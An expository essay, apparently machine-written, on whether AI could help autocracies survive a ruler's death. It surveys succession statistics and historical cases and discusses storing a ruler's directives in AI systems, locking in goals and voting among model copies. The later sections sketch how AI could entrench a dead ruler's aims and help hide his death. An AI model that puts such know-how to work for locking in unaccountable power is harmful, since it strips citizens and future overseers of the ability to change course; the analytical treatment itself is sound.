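# Succession in autocracies and the use of AI to outlast a ruler's death

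## What happens to an autocracy when its ruler dies

An autocracy is a state whose voters cannot remove the ruler in a free and fair election. He leaves when he chooses to, when someone forces him out, or when he dies. Succession, the passage of power from one ruler to the next, has long been difficult in autocracies because a ruler who has spent years removing rivals tends to leave no obvious replacement. Proposed uses of artificial intelligence (AI) that could affect succession include applying a dead ruler's instructions to new cases, imitating him, helping his staff hide his death, and speeding up the development of medicine that might postpone it.

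The claim being tested is that AI could let a regime avoid the risk of succession. It presupposes that the risk is large and that the ruler's death causes it.

A regime here means both the group that holds power and the rules it uses to choose leaders, and it can outlast any one ruler. Elites are the officials, commanders and party figures whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. A succession crisis is a struggle over who rules next that threatens the regime itself, which excludes a quarrel among ministers that ends with one of them taking power and the others returning to their posts.

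The fall of a ruler and the fall of a regime are separate events, and treating them as one causes much confusion. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) built a data set that distinguishes the two, and found that about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime. The extremists who assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt hoped to bring down his regime, but Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, replaced him and the same group went on ruling. When protesters drove out the shah of Iran in 1979, the monarchy fell with him. By 2014, the clerical regime that followed had had two Supreme Leaders, with no change in who could rise to the top.

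General René Barrientos of Bolivia died in office in 1969, and the army commander, General Alfredo Ovando, seized power from Barrientos's constitutional successor, a civilian. Although Barrientos and Ovando were both generals, Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in their preprint *New Data Set*, treat this as the end of one regime and the start of another, because a junta of senior officers had replaced an alliance of officers and civilian groups.

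### Seventy-nine deaths in office

Observers often expect a ruler's death to shake the whole system. A commentator for the Carnegie Endowment (2015), writing about Russia, called a leader's sudden departure "especially trying" for authoritarian regimes and thought them often close to collapse when it happens. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, came to nearly the opposite view. They looked at all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and gave their main results in a shorter piece, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

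When a ruler died of natural causes, the regime was still intact the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits. After five years, the figures were 76% and 32%. Coups occurred in the year of the death in 6% of cases, compared with 32% when rulers left by other means, and mass protests were also rarer. A ruler's death did little to bring about democracy, since even when the regime collapsed afterward, a new autocracy replaced it 70% of the time.

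*When dictators die, stability reigns* (Michigan State University, 2016) attributes the stability that follows a dictator's death to the elites he leaves behind. A coup or an uprising is evidence that powerful people wanted change, but when a ruler dies of natural causes, the surviving elites are people who could have moved against him and did not. They have a strong incentive to agree on a successor so that they keep their access to the spoils of office. Uzbekistan roughly followed this pattern in 2016. Islam Karimov, who had ruled since independence in 1991, died in September, and two months later his prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, was running the same system.

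Long-ruling autocrats also often die in office of natural causes. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) examined 181 autocratic leaders, excluding monarchs, who were in power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, death in office was the most common exit, at 31%. The share rose to 40% for personalist rulers, who do not share power with a strong party or junta, and to 50% for personalist rulers aged 65 or more. Frantz said in an interview, Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), that such deaths are "pretty inconsequential for the regime".

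### A fairer comparison for the 87%

The gap between 87% and 43% is wide partly because the 43% includes coups and revolts, in which somebody is often trying to bring down the regime by removing the ruler. This problem affects the coup figures even more, since a coup is itself one of the "other means" of leaving office. The comparison therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that a ruler's death is less dangerous to a regime than an attack on it.

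Geddes and colleagues cover 280 autocratic regimes in countries of more than a million people from 1946 to 2010. They count a regime as ended when an opponent wins an election and takes office, when a government with different rules for choosing leaders takes power by force, or when the ruling group itself rewrites the basic rules about who can lead. By that definition, about 2% of monarchies and about 13% of military regimes fail each year.

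The overall risk of a regime ending in a given year can be estimated from how long regimes last. Geddes and colleagues report that the median regime survived 14 years, which implies a risk of roughly 5% a year if the risk is constant. They also state that the average regime lasts about twice as long as the seven years it takes to oust the average ruler. That gives a mean of about 14 years and, on the same assumption, a risk of about 7% a year. Neither figure is exact, because real regimes do not face a constant risk, but the true rate is probably not far off.

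| | Regime in place one year later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler died in office of natural causes | 87% | 76% |
| Ruler left in another way | 43% | 32% |
| Any autocratic regime, if 5% fail each year | 95% | 77% |
| Any autocratic regime, if 7% fail each year | 93% | 70% |

A ruler's death appears to raise the risk that a regime will fall, but only briefly. About 13% of regimes that lost their ruler were gone by the following year, twice the ordinary rate. Over five years, they survived about as often as other regimes. Their survival rate fell from 87% to 76% over the last four of those years, which implies that only about 3% failed each year. If these regimes would have failed at that rate anyway, the death raised their risk roughly fourfold for a short time.

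That estimate is very uncertain. Thirteen per cent of 79 is only ten regimes, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 22%. The regimes that survived the first year were presumably the sturdier ones, so 3% is probably too low as a baseline. And "the following year" may mean anything from just over 12 months to nearly 24, depending on the month in which the ruler died. A longer window would shrink the excess over the baseline.

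Another possible objection is that long rule makes a regime durable and the ruler's death has little to do with it. Rulers who died in office had held power for 16 years on average, against seven for those who left in other ways. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz themselves argue that the longer a ruler lasts, the better his elites understand the rules of the game, including the unwritten ones.

The 2022 data suggest, roughly, that long rule alone does not keep a regime in place after its ruler goes. When rulers who had been in power for 20 years or more left by whatever route, the same regime was still there a year later in only 45% of cases. Deaths were 31% of these exits. If regimes survived those deaths at the earlier study's rate of 87%, only about a quarter survived when a long-serving ruler left in some other way. That figure is a guess, because the 87% rate comes from a different period and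 includes monarchies, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that regimes survived less often after these other exits than after deaths. Long rule did not save Hosni Mubarak's contemporaries in Tunisia or Libya. Nobody able to remove the rulers who died in office had done so, which means the 87% rate describes regimes that were mostly in working order when the ruler died.

### Where a death does bring the regime down

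The average conceals a large difference between kinds of regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 22% of highly personalised dictatorships, those without a strong party or military, collapsed when the ruler died, against 6% of dictatorships with such institutions. If those two groups make up the whole sample, that is about eight collapses against three, too few for the exact ratio to mean much. But Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) also conclude, in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, that the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands is especially likely to cause a crisis. Military and personalist regimes had a median life of eight years in the earlier data, which implies that about 8% failed in an ordinary year, well below 22%. The 6% figure is close to an institutionalised regime's risk in a year when its ruler does not die.

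In Guinea, the military has twice taken power after a president died. Ahmed Sékou Touré, the first president, had a ruling party, a legislature and regular elections. He died in March 1984 in Cleveland, Ohio, where doctors had taken him for emergency heart surgery. One week later, according to Crisis Group, officers led by Lansana Conté took power. They disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution. One of Touré's former ministers, whom Camara cites, thought the government's biggest blunder was to allow a power vacuum in the days after the death. Conté then ruled for 24 years and, according to The National's *A bad sequel plays out in Guinea*, never groomed a successor. Within hours of his death, military leaders announced a coup. PRIO's *Misconception of Power and the Case of Guinea's President Alpha Condé* criticises Touré, Conté and Condé, a third president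 whom soldiers overthrew, for failing to organise their succession.

Anne Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* compares Guinea with Tanzania to explain why Touré's institutions mattered so little. Tanzania started with similar institutions, and its ruling party has stayed in power through four peaceful changes of leader. Meng focuses on whether the rules gave anyone other than the ruler real power. She points out that merely having a party cannot explain the difference, because between 1946 and 2008 autocratic rulers had one 87% of the time, and a legislature 85% of the time. Tanzania's constitution limits presidents to two terms and names the vice president as successor if the president dies, and its presidents have kept the vice presidency filled and seldom changed who holds it. Guinea's constitution set out no clear procedure for succession. Touré went without a prime minister or a defence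 minister for more than half his time in office, and the defence ministers he did appoint lasted less than three years on average.

In Meng's account, a deputy matters because the job gives him resources and followers of his own, and because other elites know who he is and can rally round him. They then have less to fight about when the ruler dies. The same qualities make a deputy dangerous to a living ruler, who often prefers to name no heir. Her Tanzanian example only partly tests this account, because Julius Nyerere, the founding president, retired in 1985 and handed power to a man he had picked. His party showed that it could manage a planned handover while he was still alive, which is easier than managing one after a sudden death.

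A written succession rule does not always determine who takes power. Uzbekistan's constitution assigned the interim presidency to the chairman of the Senate, but the elites agreed on the prime minister instead, and the regime continued undisturbed. In Bolivia in 1969, the elites did not agree on a candidate, and the army removed the successor named in the constitution. A written rule helps most when it names someone the other elites would have accepted anyway or cannot easily defy.

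A ruling family, like a ruling party, can keep a regime in power when its leader changes. Geddes and colleagues put the yearly chance that a monarch loses his throne at about 5%, more than double the chance that the monarchy falls. The family can replace one member with another and leave the rest of the regime intact, and it seldom jails or kills the one it removes. Families have also passed on power within the same regime in some republics, as the Duvaliers did in Haiti and the Somozas did in Nicaragua, though Geddes and colleagues note that succession within the same regime is less common in personalist dictatorships than in other autocracies.

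Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that countries with recent coups or protests ran a higher risk of instability when their ruler died. Protesters who have organised before already have networks and know how to use them, and the ruler's death gives them an occasion to do so.

### Why elites may move before the death

All these figures count from the ruler's death. But elites who expect him to die soon may begin looking for his replacement while he is still in office, and that expectation can then do more harm than the death itself.

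*Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) analyzes this using selectorate theory, which explains how rulers buy support. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with at least a nominal say in who rules. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. He rewards its members partly with public goods, which everybody enjoys, and partly with private rewards, which only members receive. In an autocracy W is small, so private rewards cost little to provide, and a member who loses his place loses a great deal.

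Consider a member of the coalition whom a rival approaches. An established and healthy ruler has already purged the people he distrusted, so this member can count on keeping his place. The rival needs him now but may drop him later, and the theory puts the chance that he stays in the rival's lasting coalition at W/S. Let h be the probability that the present ruler lives through the next period. If he lives, the member keeps his place. If he dies, a new ruler reshuffles the coalition and the member is back to a chance of W/S. Loyalty therefore offers him a place with probability h + (1 − h)W/S. Subtracting the W/S that defection offers leaves the ruler's advantage:

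advantage = δ × h × (1 − W/S) × (value of a place in the coalition)

Here δ is the weight that people give to future rewards, and the advantage of loyalty is proportional to h, the ruler's chance of living through the period. Suppose a ruler needs 50 backers from a pool of 1,000. While he is healthy, a backer who stays loyal is 95 percentage points more likely to keep his place than one who defects. Once the backers think the ruler has only an even chance of living through the period, the margin falls to 47.5 points, and when he is on his deathbed it falls to zero. To keep their loyalty, he must pay them more now or hide his illness from them.

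Any remedy for the succession problem would have to work on one of the formula's two terms. Longer life would raise h, and a well-kept secret would raise the elites' estimate of it. Instructions that outlive the ruler would have to work on the other term, by convincing his backers that they will keep their places after he is gone. A guarantee first produced on the day of the funeral would do little good, because the backers make their calculation earlier.

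To test the theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extended a standard data set of national leaders, covering both democracies and autocracies, to the end of 2016. They then used obituaries to find the cause of death for each leader who died within ten years of leaving office. Of these 1,048 leaders, 446 had a chronic illness, such as cancer, that close advisers would have noticed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith could not observe what the advisers knew, so they used the date and cause of death as a stand-in. Their measure of closeness to death equals 1 in the year a leader dies, one half in the year before, one third in the year before that, and zero more than five years before death. The main analysis covers 1,473 leaders and 1,220 domestic removals. Leaders who die in office leave the analysis at that point, and their deaths are not counted as removals.

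In the year they died of a chronic illness, leaders faced nearly four times the risk of removal that healthy leaders did. For leaders who died of other natural causes, the risk was about two and a half times as high. The economy also grew faster as chronically ill leaders approached death. That is what one would expect if they were spending more to keep their supporters, and it is some evidence against the rival explanation that sick rulers fall because illness makes them govern badly.

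The evidence supports the theory less well for autocracies in particular. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found no significant difference between small and large coalitions in how much approaching death raised the risk, so their data do not establish that illness is more dangerous to an autocrat than to a prime minister. The clearest result is that chronic illness raised the risk of removal through regular means by about 70% for a leader with a year to live. The estimate for coups and revolts was similar in size but not significant at the usual 5% level, since it was about 1.7 times its standard error and the threshold is roughly 2. The risk also rose before non-chronic deaths, which is puzzling if rulers whose deaths come as a surprise are supposed to be safer. This may be partly because the group includes many heart attacks and deaths from "natural causes" that the coders could not classify,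 and some of those leaders were probably visibly ill. Losing office may also hasten some deaths, which would account for part of the correlation.

Age alone is a poor guide to whether a ruler will be overthrown, and a diagnosed illness is a better one. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that being ten years older raises a ruler's risk of irregular removal by about 60%, but Frantz told VOA Learning English that her study with Kendall-Taylor had not found old rulers more likely to be overthrown. The two studies cover different sets of leaders, and autocrats who reach old age are by definition good at surviving.

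The health study also counts the removal of rulers, including cases where insiders may have saved the regime by replacing a dying man with his deputy. But it shows that the 87% leaves out some dying rulers. If a ruler's backers desert him six months before his illness would have killed him, his exit is recorded as a revolt or a coup, not as one of the 79 deaths. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 as examples. Both were chronically ill, and both fell to mass movements that their supporters did not put down. Iran's monarchy ended with the shah's flight, a collapse that counts of deaths in office leave out.

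## How dead founders governed before AI

A ruler's backers have less reason to desert him if they expect to keep their positions after he dies. He can try to reassure them by leaving rules that his successors will follow. If this works, he has posthumous authority, meaning that living people exercise power in his name and treat his wishes as binding.

Founders tried to keep governing after death long before computers, using written laws, remembered sayings and chosen heirs. Examples from autocracies include North Korea, Ming China and Franco's Spain. A non-state example is the Christian Science church, whose founder wrote rules that required her own consent. The disputes after her death went to court, where judges set out the arguments in detail.

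### North Korea's Eternal President

Kim Il Sung led North Korea from its foundation in 1948 until he died of a heart attack in July 1994. He left a large body of teachings and a son, Kim Jong Il, who already commanded the army. Members of the party's Political Bureau wanted the son to become president, but he declined within two weeks. In talks to senior officials, published in an official English edition as *Comrade Kim Il Sung Is the Eternal President of Our Republic* (Kim Jong Il, 2022), he argued that nobody but his father could ever hold the title and that the state should abolish the office.

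He gave up very little by declining. He told the officials that his father had repeatedly advised him not to become too absorbed in administration and the economy, and to concentrate on the party and the army. He would therefore run those two, in keeping with his father's "lifetime instructions". Responsibility for the economy fell to the Administration Council, the country's cabinet, which was convenient for him because the economy was already failing and famine soon followed.

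By October, some officials wanted to form new leadership bodies for the party and the state. Kim Jong Il refused, saying it would be improper while people were still grieving, and extended the mourning period, which eventually lasted three years. Many normal party and government activities stopped, and Kim Jong Il governed by what became known as his father's "last injunctions". He became party general secretary only in October 1997, although he had held supreme power throughout. In September 1998, a revised constitution abolished the presidency and made Kim Il Sung the Eternal President. The National Defence Commission, which Kim Jong Il already chaired, became the strongest body in the state.

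Kim Il Sung's injunctions in principle bound everyone, including his successor, Kim Jong Il, who was also the main witness to what they were. Much of the advice Kim Jong Il cited was advice his father had given him personally, so nobody else could dispute it. He also reported that his father's last instruction to the army, in April 1994, was to loyally support its supreme commander, who was Kim Jong Il himself.

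When Kim Il Sung's instructions conflicted, his son Kim Jong Il chose between them. In an October 1994 talk, Kim Jong Il called for both an economic strategy that put agriculture, light industry and foreign trade first and for giving military affairs prominence throughout society. It was not clear from his father's wishes which should get the money when there was too little for both. Kim Jong Il later called his policy "military-first". North Korean officials also described a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons as Kim Il Sung's dying wish, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

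An essay from the period, *DPRK After Kim Il Sung*, predicted that this kind of arrangement would weaken the heir. It distinguished between agreeing to a set of rules and agreeing to whatever the rules later produce. Kim Il Sung's charisma had secured both kinds of consent, it argued, but after his death other leaders would probably accept the rules they had inherited and dispute how to interpret them, which would erode his son's hold on power. The distinction is sound, but the forecast was wrong. Kim Jong Il ruled until he died in 2011 and passed power to his own son. Few people were probably willing to dispute his interpretation while he commanded the army.

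He also had little to gain from discrediting his father, because he ruled as his father's son. In the October talk, he argued that Nikita Khrushchev's attack on Stalin had made communists lose the people's trust, and that attacks of this kind had led to the later collapse of socialism in several countries.

The family's rule has outlasted some of the founder's wishes. Kim Jong Il called national reunification one of his father's last wishes and said the country should achieve it "at any cost". At the end of 2023, Kim Jong Un, the founder's grandson, abandoned reunification as a goal, and the state soon demolished a monument to it in Pyongyang. By then he had his own hold on the army and party, and apparently no longer needed to uphold his grandfather's wish.

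### The Ming founder's Ancestral Injunctions

Zhu Yuanzhang, the Hongwu Emperor, founded China's Ming dynasty in 1368. Five years later, he wrote a book of rules for his descendants, the Ancestral Injunctions, and he issued the final version in 1395. Its thirteen sections covered subjects including the conduct of the imperial household, ritual, law, the palace guards and public works. He forbade his descendants to change a single word. He had abolished the office of chancellor, which he thought too powerful, and he ordered death for any official who proposed restoring it.

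The emperor had stationed his sons around the country as princes, several of them with armies on the northern frontier. Under one of his rules, if treacherous ministers gained control of the court, the princes were to ready their troops and wait for a secret order from the reigning emperor. Once they had dealt with the ministers, they were to withdraw.

The Hongwu Emperor died in 1398, and his 20-year-old grandson, the Jianwen Emperor, succeeded him. Two advisers, Huang Zicheng and Qi Tai, persuaded the new emperor to reduce the power of his uncles. One uncle, Zhu Di, the Prince of Yan, rebelled in August 1399, citing his father's rule about treacherous ministers and naming the two advisers as the culprits. He did not have the secret order the rule required, because he was fighting the emperor he claimed to be rescuing. After three years of war, he took the capital, Nanjing, in July 1402.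 The Jianwen Emperor disappeared, probably killed in a fire at the palace. Zhu Di took the throne as the Yongle Emperor and executed Huang Zicheng.

The founder had planned for princes to put down disloyal ministers, but not for a prince who would use the rule as a pretext. The wording was against Zhu Di, because only the emperor could issue the secret order, and the emperor was the founder's grandson, whom Zhu Di was fighting. But nobody could ask the dead founder whether the rule allowed an exception if his grandson was captive or misled. Zhu Di settled the question by force and, once in power, ordered historians to rewrite the official record of his father's reign so that he looked more like the rightful heir.

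He then did much of what he had gone to war to prevent. He took troops away from the remaining princes, since he knew from his own revolt that a prince with an army could take the throne. In 1406 he invaded Annam, now northern Vietnam, although his father had put it on a list of countries that the dynasty should not attack.

Later emperors followed the ban on chancellors more closely. None of them restored the office in the nearly two and a half centuries before the dynasty fell in 1644. The rule suited every emperor, because a chancellor would have been a rival centre of power. But someone still had to do the chancellor's work, and a group of grand secretaries gradually took on much of it under a humbler title, so emperors could obey the letter of the rule and work around it when they had to.

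### Franco's succession laws

Francisco Franco ruled Spain from the end of its civil war in 1939 until his death on 20 November 1975. Unlike Zhu Yuanzhang, he had no dynasty to hand power to. His succession law of 1947 declared Spain a kingdom, made him head of state for life and allowed him to choose the next king. The government reported that 95% of valid votes in a referendum approved it. A 1958 law declared the principles of his political organisation, the National Movement, permanent and unalterable.

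In 1969, Franco named Juan Carlos, a grandson of the last king, as his successor. Juan Carlos swore to uphold the regime's principles and its constitutional laws, known as the Fundamental Laws. Franco's parliament (the Cortes) and every senior official had to uphold them too. Franco's trusted deputy, Admiral Luis Carrero Blanco, might have held the new king to his oath, but Basque separatists killed the admiral in 1973.

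Juan Carlos became king two days after Franco died. His former tutor, Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, soon became president of the Cortes. Any Fundamental Law could be amended by a vote of the Cortes followed by a referendum, and the declaration that the regime's principles were unalterable was itself part of a Fundamental Law. Fernández-Miranda had concluded that the Cortes could amend that law like the others, so the king could dismantle the system without breaking his oath.

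In July 1976 the king appointed Adolfo Suárez, a former head of the National Movement, as prime minister. Suárez's Political Reform Law provided for an elected parliament, so the members of the Cortes had to vote on whether to abolish their own chamber. On 18 November 1976, two days short of a year after Franco's death, they passed it by 425 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions. Voters approved it overwhelmingly in a referendum the following month. Spain held free elections in June 1977, and the constitution of December 1978 repealed Franco's Fundamental Laws just over three years after his death.

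The hardliners who wanted to preserve the regime had the better claim to know what Franco intended, since he had surely not meant the amendment procedure to be used this way. But he could no longer replace the king or dismiss a deputy, and the people who could do so had decided that the old system had little future. The king had reason to fear that if his throne rested only on Franco's laws, it would fall with them. Many of the deputies could hope for a career under the new rules or at least a quiet retirement. An amnesty law in October 1977 freed the dictatorship's opponents and also protected its officials from prosecution, so whatever security Franco's followers had after 1977 came from the reformers and not from his instructions.

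In February 1981, some officers tried to reverse course by force and seized the parliament building. The coup failed after the king, Franco's chosen heir, opposed it on television. He had by then become one of the main obstacles to restoring anything like Franco's rule.

### A church that needed its founder's consent

Mary Baker Eddy founded the Christian Science church in Boston and governed it until she died on 3 December 1910, at 89. The Church Manual, first published in 1895, contained the church's rules. According to the Mary Baker Eddy Library, the book grew and changed many times before her death. She proposed or approved nearly all of its by-laws and held the title of Pastor Emeritus.

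The by-laws in the *Manual of the Mother Church* gave Mary Baker Eddy several kinds of power, and her death in 1910 affected them differently. The directors had to tell her whom they proposed to elect as Readers, who conduct the services, and could not choose anyone she objected to. This rule caused no difficulty after her death, since she could no longer object. The directors could fill a vacancy on their five-member board only "after the candidate is approved by the Pastor Emeritus", which was Eddy's title. Read literally, this meant that they could never replace anyone after she died, and the board would eventually die out. A director could lose his seat by "a majority vote or the request of Mrs. Eddy", so the board could still remove members without her.

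Thirty-two by-laws required Mary Baker Eddy's consent in some form, and another barred any revision of the Manual without it. Some of her followers saw the problem while she was alive and urged her to remove the clauses. Her cousin Henry Moore Baker, a lawyer, assured them that where she could no longer act, her authority would pass to the directors as the next in line. She kept the clauses. In a letter held by the Mary Baker Eddy Library, she told the directors never to abandon the by-laws, which would remain to guide them if she was not with them in person. The instruction to keep the rules was clear, but it didn't help the directors with a rule that needed her signature.

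After her death, some people thought the church should dissolve. Others wanted the trustees of its publishing society, whom she had appointed under a separate deed in 1898, to act as an independent authority. The directors and the trustees quarreled over who controlled the church's publications, apparently after the trustees' business manager sent out a pamphlet that the directors had asked him to hold back. The society made large profits, which went to the church. In March 1919, the directors voted to remove one of the trustees and one of their own colleagues, John Dittemore. Both decisions came before the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts.

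The trustee's case depended on the First Members, a small group who had once held all the votes in the church. Eddy's deed gave the power to remove trustees to the directors and the First Members acting together. The church had disbanded the First Members in 1908, with her approval, but nobody had amended the deed. A court-appointed investigator, called a master, concluded that the directors could not remove a trustee alone. In 1921, the court disagreed and held that the power had passed to the directors with the rest of the First Members' functions.

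The judges applied the same approach in *John V. Dittemore vs. Adam H. Dickey & others* (1924). They would supply an intention the founder had not expressed only if the document as a whole made it clear. This is probably the closest anyone came in these four cases to asking a dead founder a new question and getting an impartial answer.

Dittemore complained that his colleagues had dismissed him unfairly, and the master partly supported him. He found that the other directors disliked Dittemore and could not judge him impartially, although their main motive was to remove an obstacle to a settlement with the trustees. The court upheld the dismissal anyway. Eddy could have removed a director simply by asking, without charges, a hearing or reasons, and the judges saw force in the argument that a majority of the directors could do the same. As long as the directors acted in good faith, the court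 would not ask whether they had acted wisely. One of the three directors who voted for the dismissal, William Rathvon, had been among those who urged Eddy to take out the consent clauses.

Neither judgment decided what should happen when a by-law required Eddy's consent after her death, though later accounts often treat the 1921 ruling as proof that Baker was right about those clauses. But the judgments left the directors in control, and the board went on filling its vacancies. The clauses still have some force among the church's members. In 1991, the church published a book it had earlier refused as incompatible with Eddy's teaching. Publishing it stood to bring the church a large bequest under two wills. Critics accused the directors of violating the consent clauses for money, and another lawsuit followed.

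### When a dead founder's rules hold

All four founders failed to anticipate something important when they wrote their rules. Zhu Yuanzhang did not plan for an ambitious prince, and Eddy's deed depended on a committee that she later allowed the church to abolish. More careful drafting would have fixed some of these gaps, but nobody can foresee every situation that might arise over decades.

When a founder's instructions left a gap, someone living had to decide what the founder would have wanted, and that person usually had an interest in the answer. Kim Jong Il and Zhu Di both interpreted their fathers' wishes to their own advantage. Only the church had an independent court that both sides would obey, because it operated inside a state that could enforce the judgment. An autocracy has no such state above it. Its own judges normally answer to the ruler, and a succession struggle is partly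 about who the ruler is.

The founders also could not punish people who disobeyed them after their deaths. Zhu Yuanzhang set the death penalty for proposing that a chancellor be appointed, but it was a threat only while an emperor was willing to carry it out. Eddy could dismiss a director by requesting it, but that power ended when she died.

The best explanation for which rules survived is whether people with power gained from keeping them. The Kims needed a revered founder, Ming emperors did not want chancellors, and the church's directors owed their authority to the Manual. Juan Carlos and most of the Cortes had more to gain from replacing Franco's laws. But these four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often each outcome happens. The explanation can also become circular, because one can nearly always find someone who benefited from a rule that lasted.

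A better test is whether powerful people kept a rule when it was inconvenient. The church's directors have kept the bar on revising the Manual, which stops them from adding or rewriting by-laws, although they got around the consent clauses when they had to. Many members believe that Eddy's wishes bind the church, and the directors would lose their support by breaking the rule openly. A founder's standing with followers can therefore give later leaders a reason to obey a rule even if they would prefer to drop it. Franco's standing was not enough to save his laws, and Kim Jong Un evidently judged that he could safely drop reunification.

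An AI could in principle remove some of these limits. A system given Zhu Yuanzhang's instructions could have applied them to situations he never wrote about. If a general had asked whether a prince was allowed to march without the secret order, the system would probably have said no. A clear, public answer could have made a small difference, because waverers would have found it harder to claim that both sides had a case. But the general would still have had to decide whether to fight Zhu Di, and he would have had much the same to gain or lose.

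## Leaving instructions for an AI to apply

AI-held directives are a ruler's instructions, stored in an AI system that applies them to new cases. A ruler who wanted such a system to answer the general's question would have to prepare it before he died. Unlike Zhu Di, the system would not gain a throne by misreading the instructions.

Suppose the ruler of a country that imports its wheat wants his party to stay in power, bread to stay cheap, and the state never to borrow from abroad. He writes down these aims in order of priority and adds a few hundred sample rulings, some from his years in office and some on invented cases. The rulings show how much of one aim he would give up for another, which a ranking does not show.

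His engineers then have to get this material into a language model, a system that learns from a vast amount of text to produce more of it. The simplest way is a prompt, text that the model receives along with each question. A prompt is easy to check but also easy to change. A specification is a longer document that sets out the rules and which of them prevails when they conflict. AI companies already write such documents for their own products. The engineers can also train the model on the specification and the sample rulings, so that its behaviour changes even when the document is not in the prompt. Training makes the instructions harder to alter on a whim, but also harder to inspect.

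If drought doubles the price of wheat after the ruler dies, an official might describe the situation to the system and ask whether the state may borrow. The system gives a ruling with reasons, and treasury staff carry it out or software blocks or releases the payment. If the work passes through several AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions), one of the ruler's limits may be lost in a hand-off. *MasDrift* (2026), a test of such hand-offs, counts this as a failure even if no agent has yet broken the limit, because the agent doing the work no longer has it.

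### Storing a ruler's aims without loss

*AGI and Lock-in*, an essay by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the fullest argument that such a system could work. It was first posted on an online forum in 2022, and the research group Forethought published it in 2023. The essay considers whether an institution could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, but much of the argument also applies to one dead ruler and a few decades. The argument is about whether his aims survive, which is a separate question from whether his regime does. The essay cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, where the regimes outlasted several leaders.

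Writing preserves too little of an author's thinking to settle new questions. For example, nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas that later technology created. Over a long period, an AI system could ask the ruler how he would handle many borderline cases and keep a large record of what he said and did.

Engineers can copy that record exactly. If they store every piece of data several times and use the most common value, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Keeping copies in different cities protects against fires and earthquakes. Over thirty years, ordinary backups would probably be enough.

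Perfect storage does not guarantee constant behaviour, however. A system that helps to run a country must learn about new people, prices and enemies. If its goals are bound up with everything else it has learned, as people's seem to be, new learning could change them. Error correction would not catch this, because the computer would be working properly. A commenter in the online debate *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable* objects that believers in stable AI assume error correction works for the behaviour of a whole system as it does for stored bits.

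Finnveden and colleagues accept that correct storage leaves this gap. To get around it, they propose that the institution keep the original system in storage and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case comes up. Each copy has no experience from after the ruler's approval that could have made it drift, and it learns only what it needs to judge the case.

The way someone presents a case can still sway the answer, so the institution starts several copies and gives each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies can comment on how to brief one another and discuss their conclusions. If some still err at random, a majority vote removes most of the error. For routine tasks, the institution can use more experienced systems and have fresh copies check their work.

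The same procedure can reveal drift. It is a warning sign if the copies' rulings depend on the order they read the arguments in, or if a fresh copy rejects an accurate summary of what a more experienced one proposes. If nobody can resolve the disagreement, the institution can choose a safe second-best option or keep the troublesome argument away from its systems.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that all this is feasible, but mostly leave aside how likely it is to happen. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Their claim also depends on a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. They expect solving a fairly easy version of that problem would be enough, since the system need not be much more capable than a person and its values need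 only be close to its makers'.

They call their argument about preserving information solid but are less certain about alignment and drift, where they cannot rule out every possible cause. Their claim about millions of years also requires an institution that no rival can challenge militarily or economically. A dead ruler's staff would lack that protection, but would need the system to last only a tiny fraction of that time.

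### How much a vote helps

Suppose the official puts the question about borrowing to five copies. Each gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least three copies are wrong, which has a probability of:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The panel therefore errs in about 0.9% of cases. If all five copies always make the same mistakes, it errs in 10% of cases, and four of the copies add nothing. The true rate is probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of each copy's errors come from something all five share, such as an ambiguous sentence in the ruler's instructions. The panel then errs in about 5.1% of cases, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 5%.

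*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. Let N voters each be right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between any two of them. The variance of the share of voters who are right is:

p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

When ρ is zero, the variance approaches zero as N grows, so a large panel becomes very reliable. With any positive correlation, the variance levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, five voters are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones by this measure, and an unlimited number are equivalent to two.

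Tests of actual models suggest that their errors are highly correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

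*SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers. The best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06%, and letting the judges debate did not help. Using more accurate models may not make panels more useful, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

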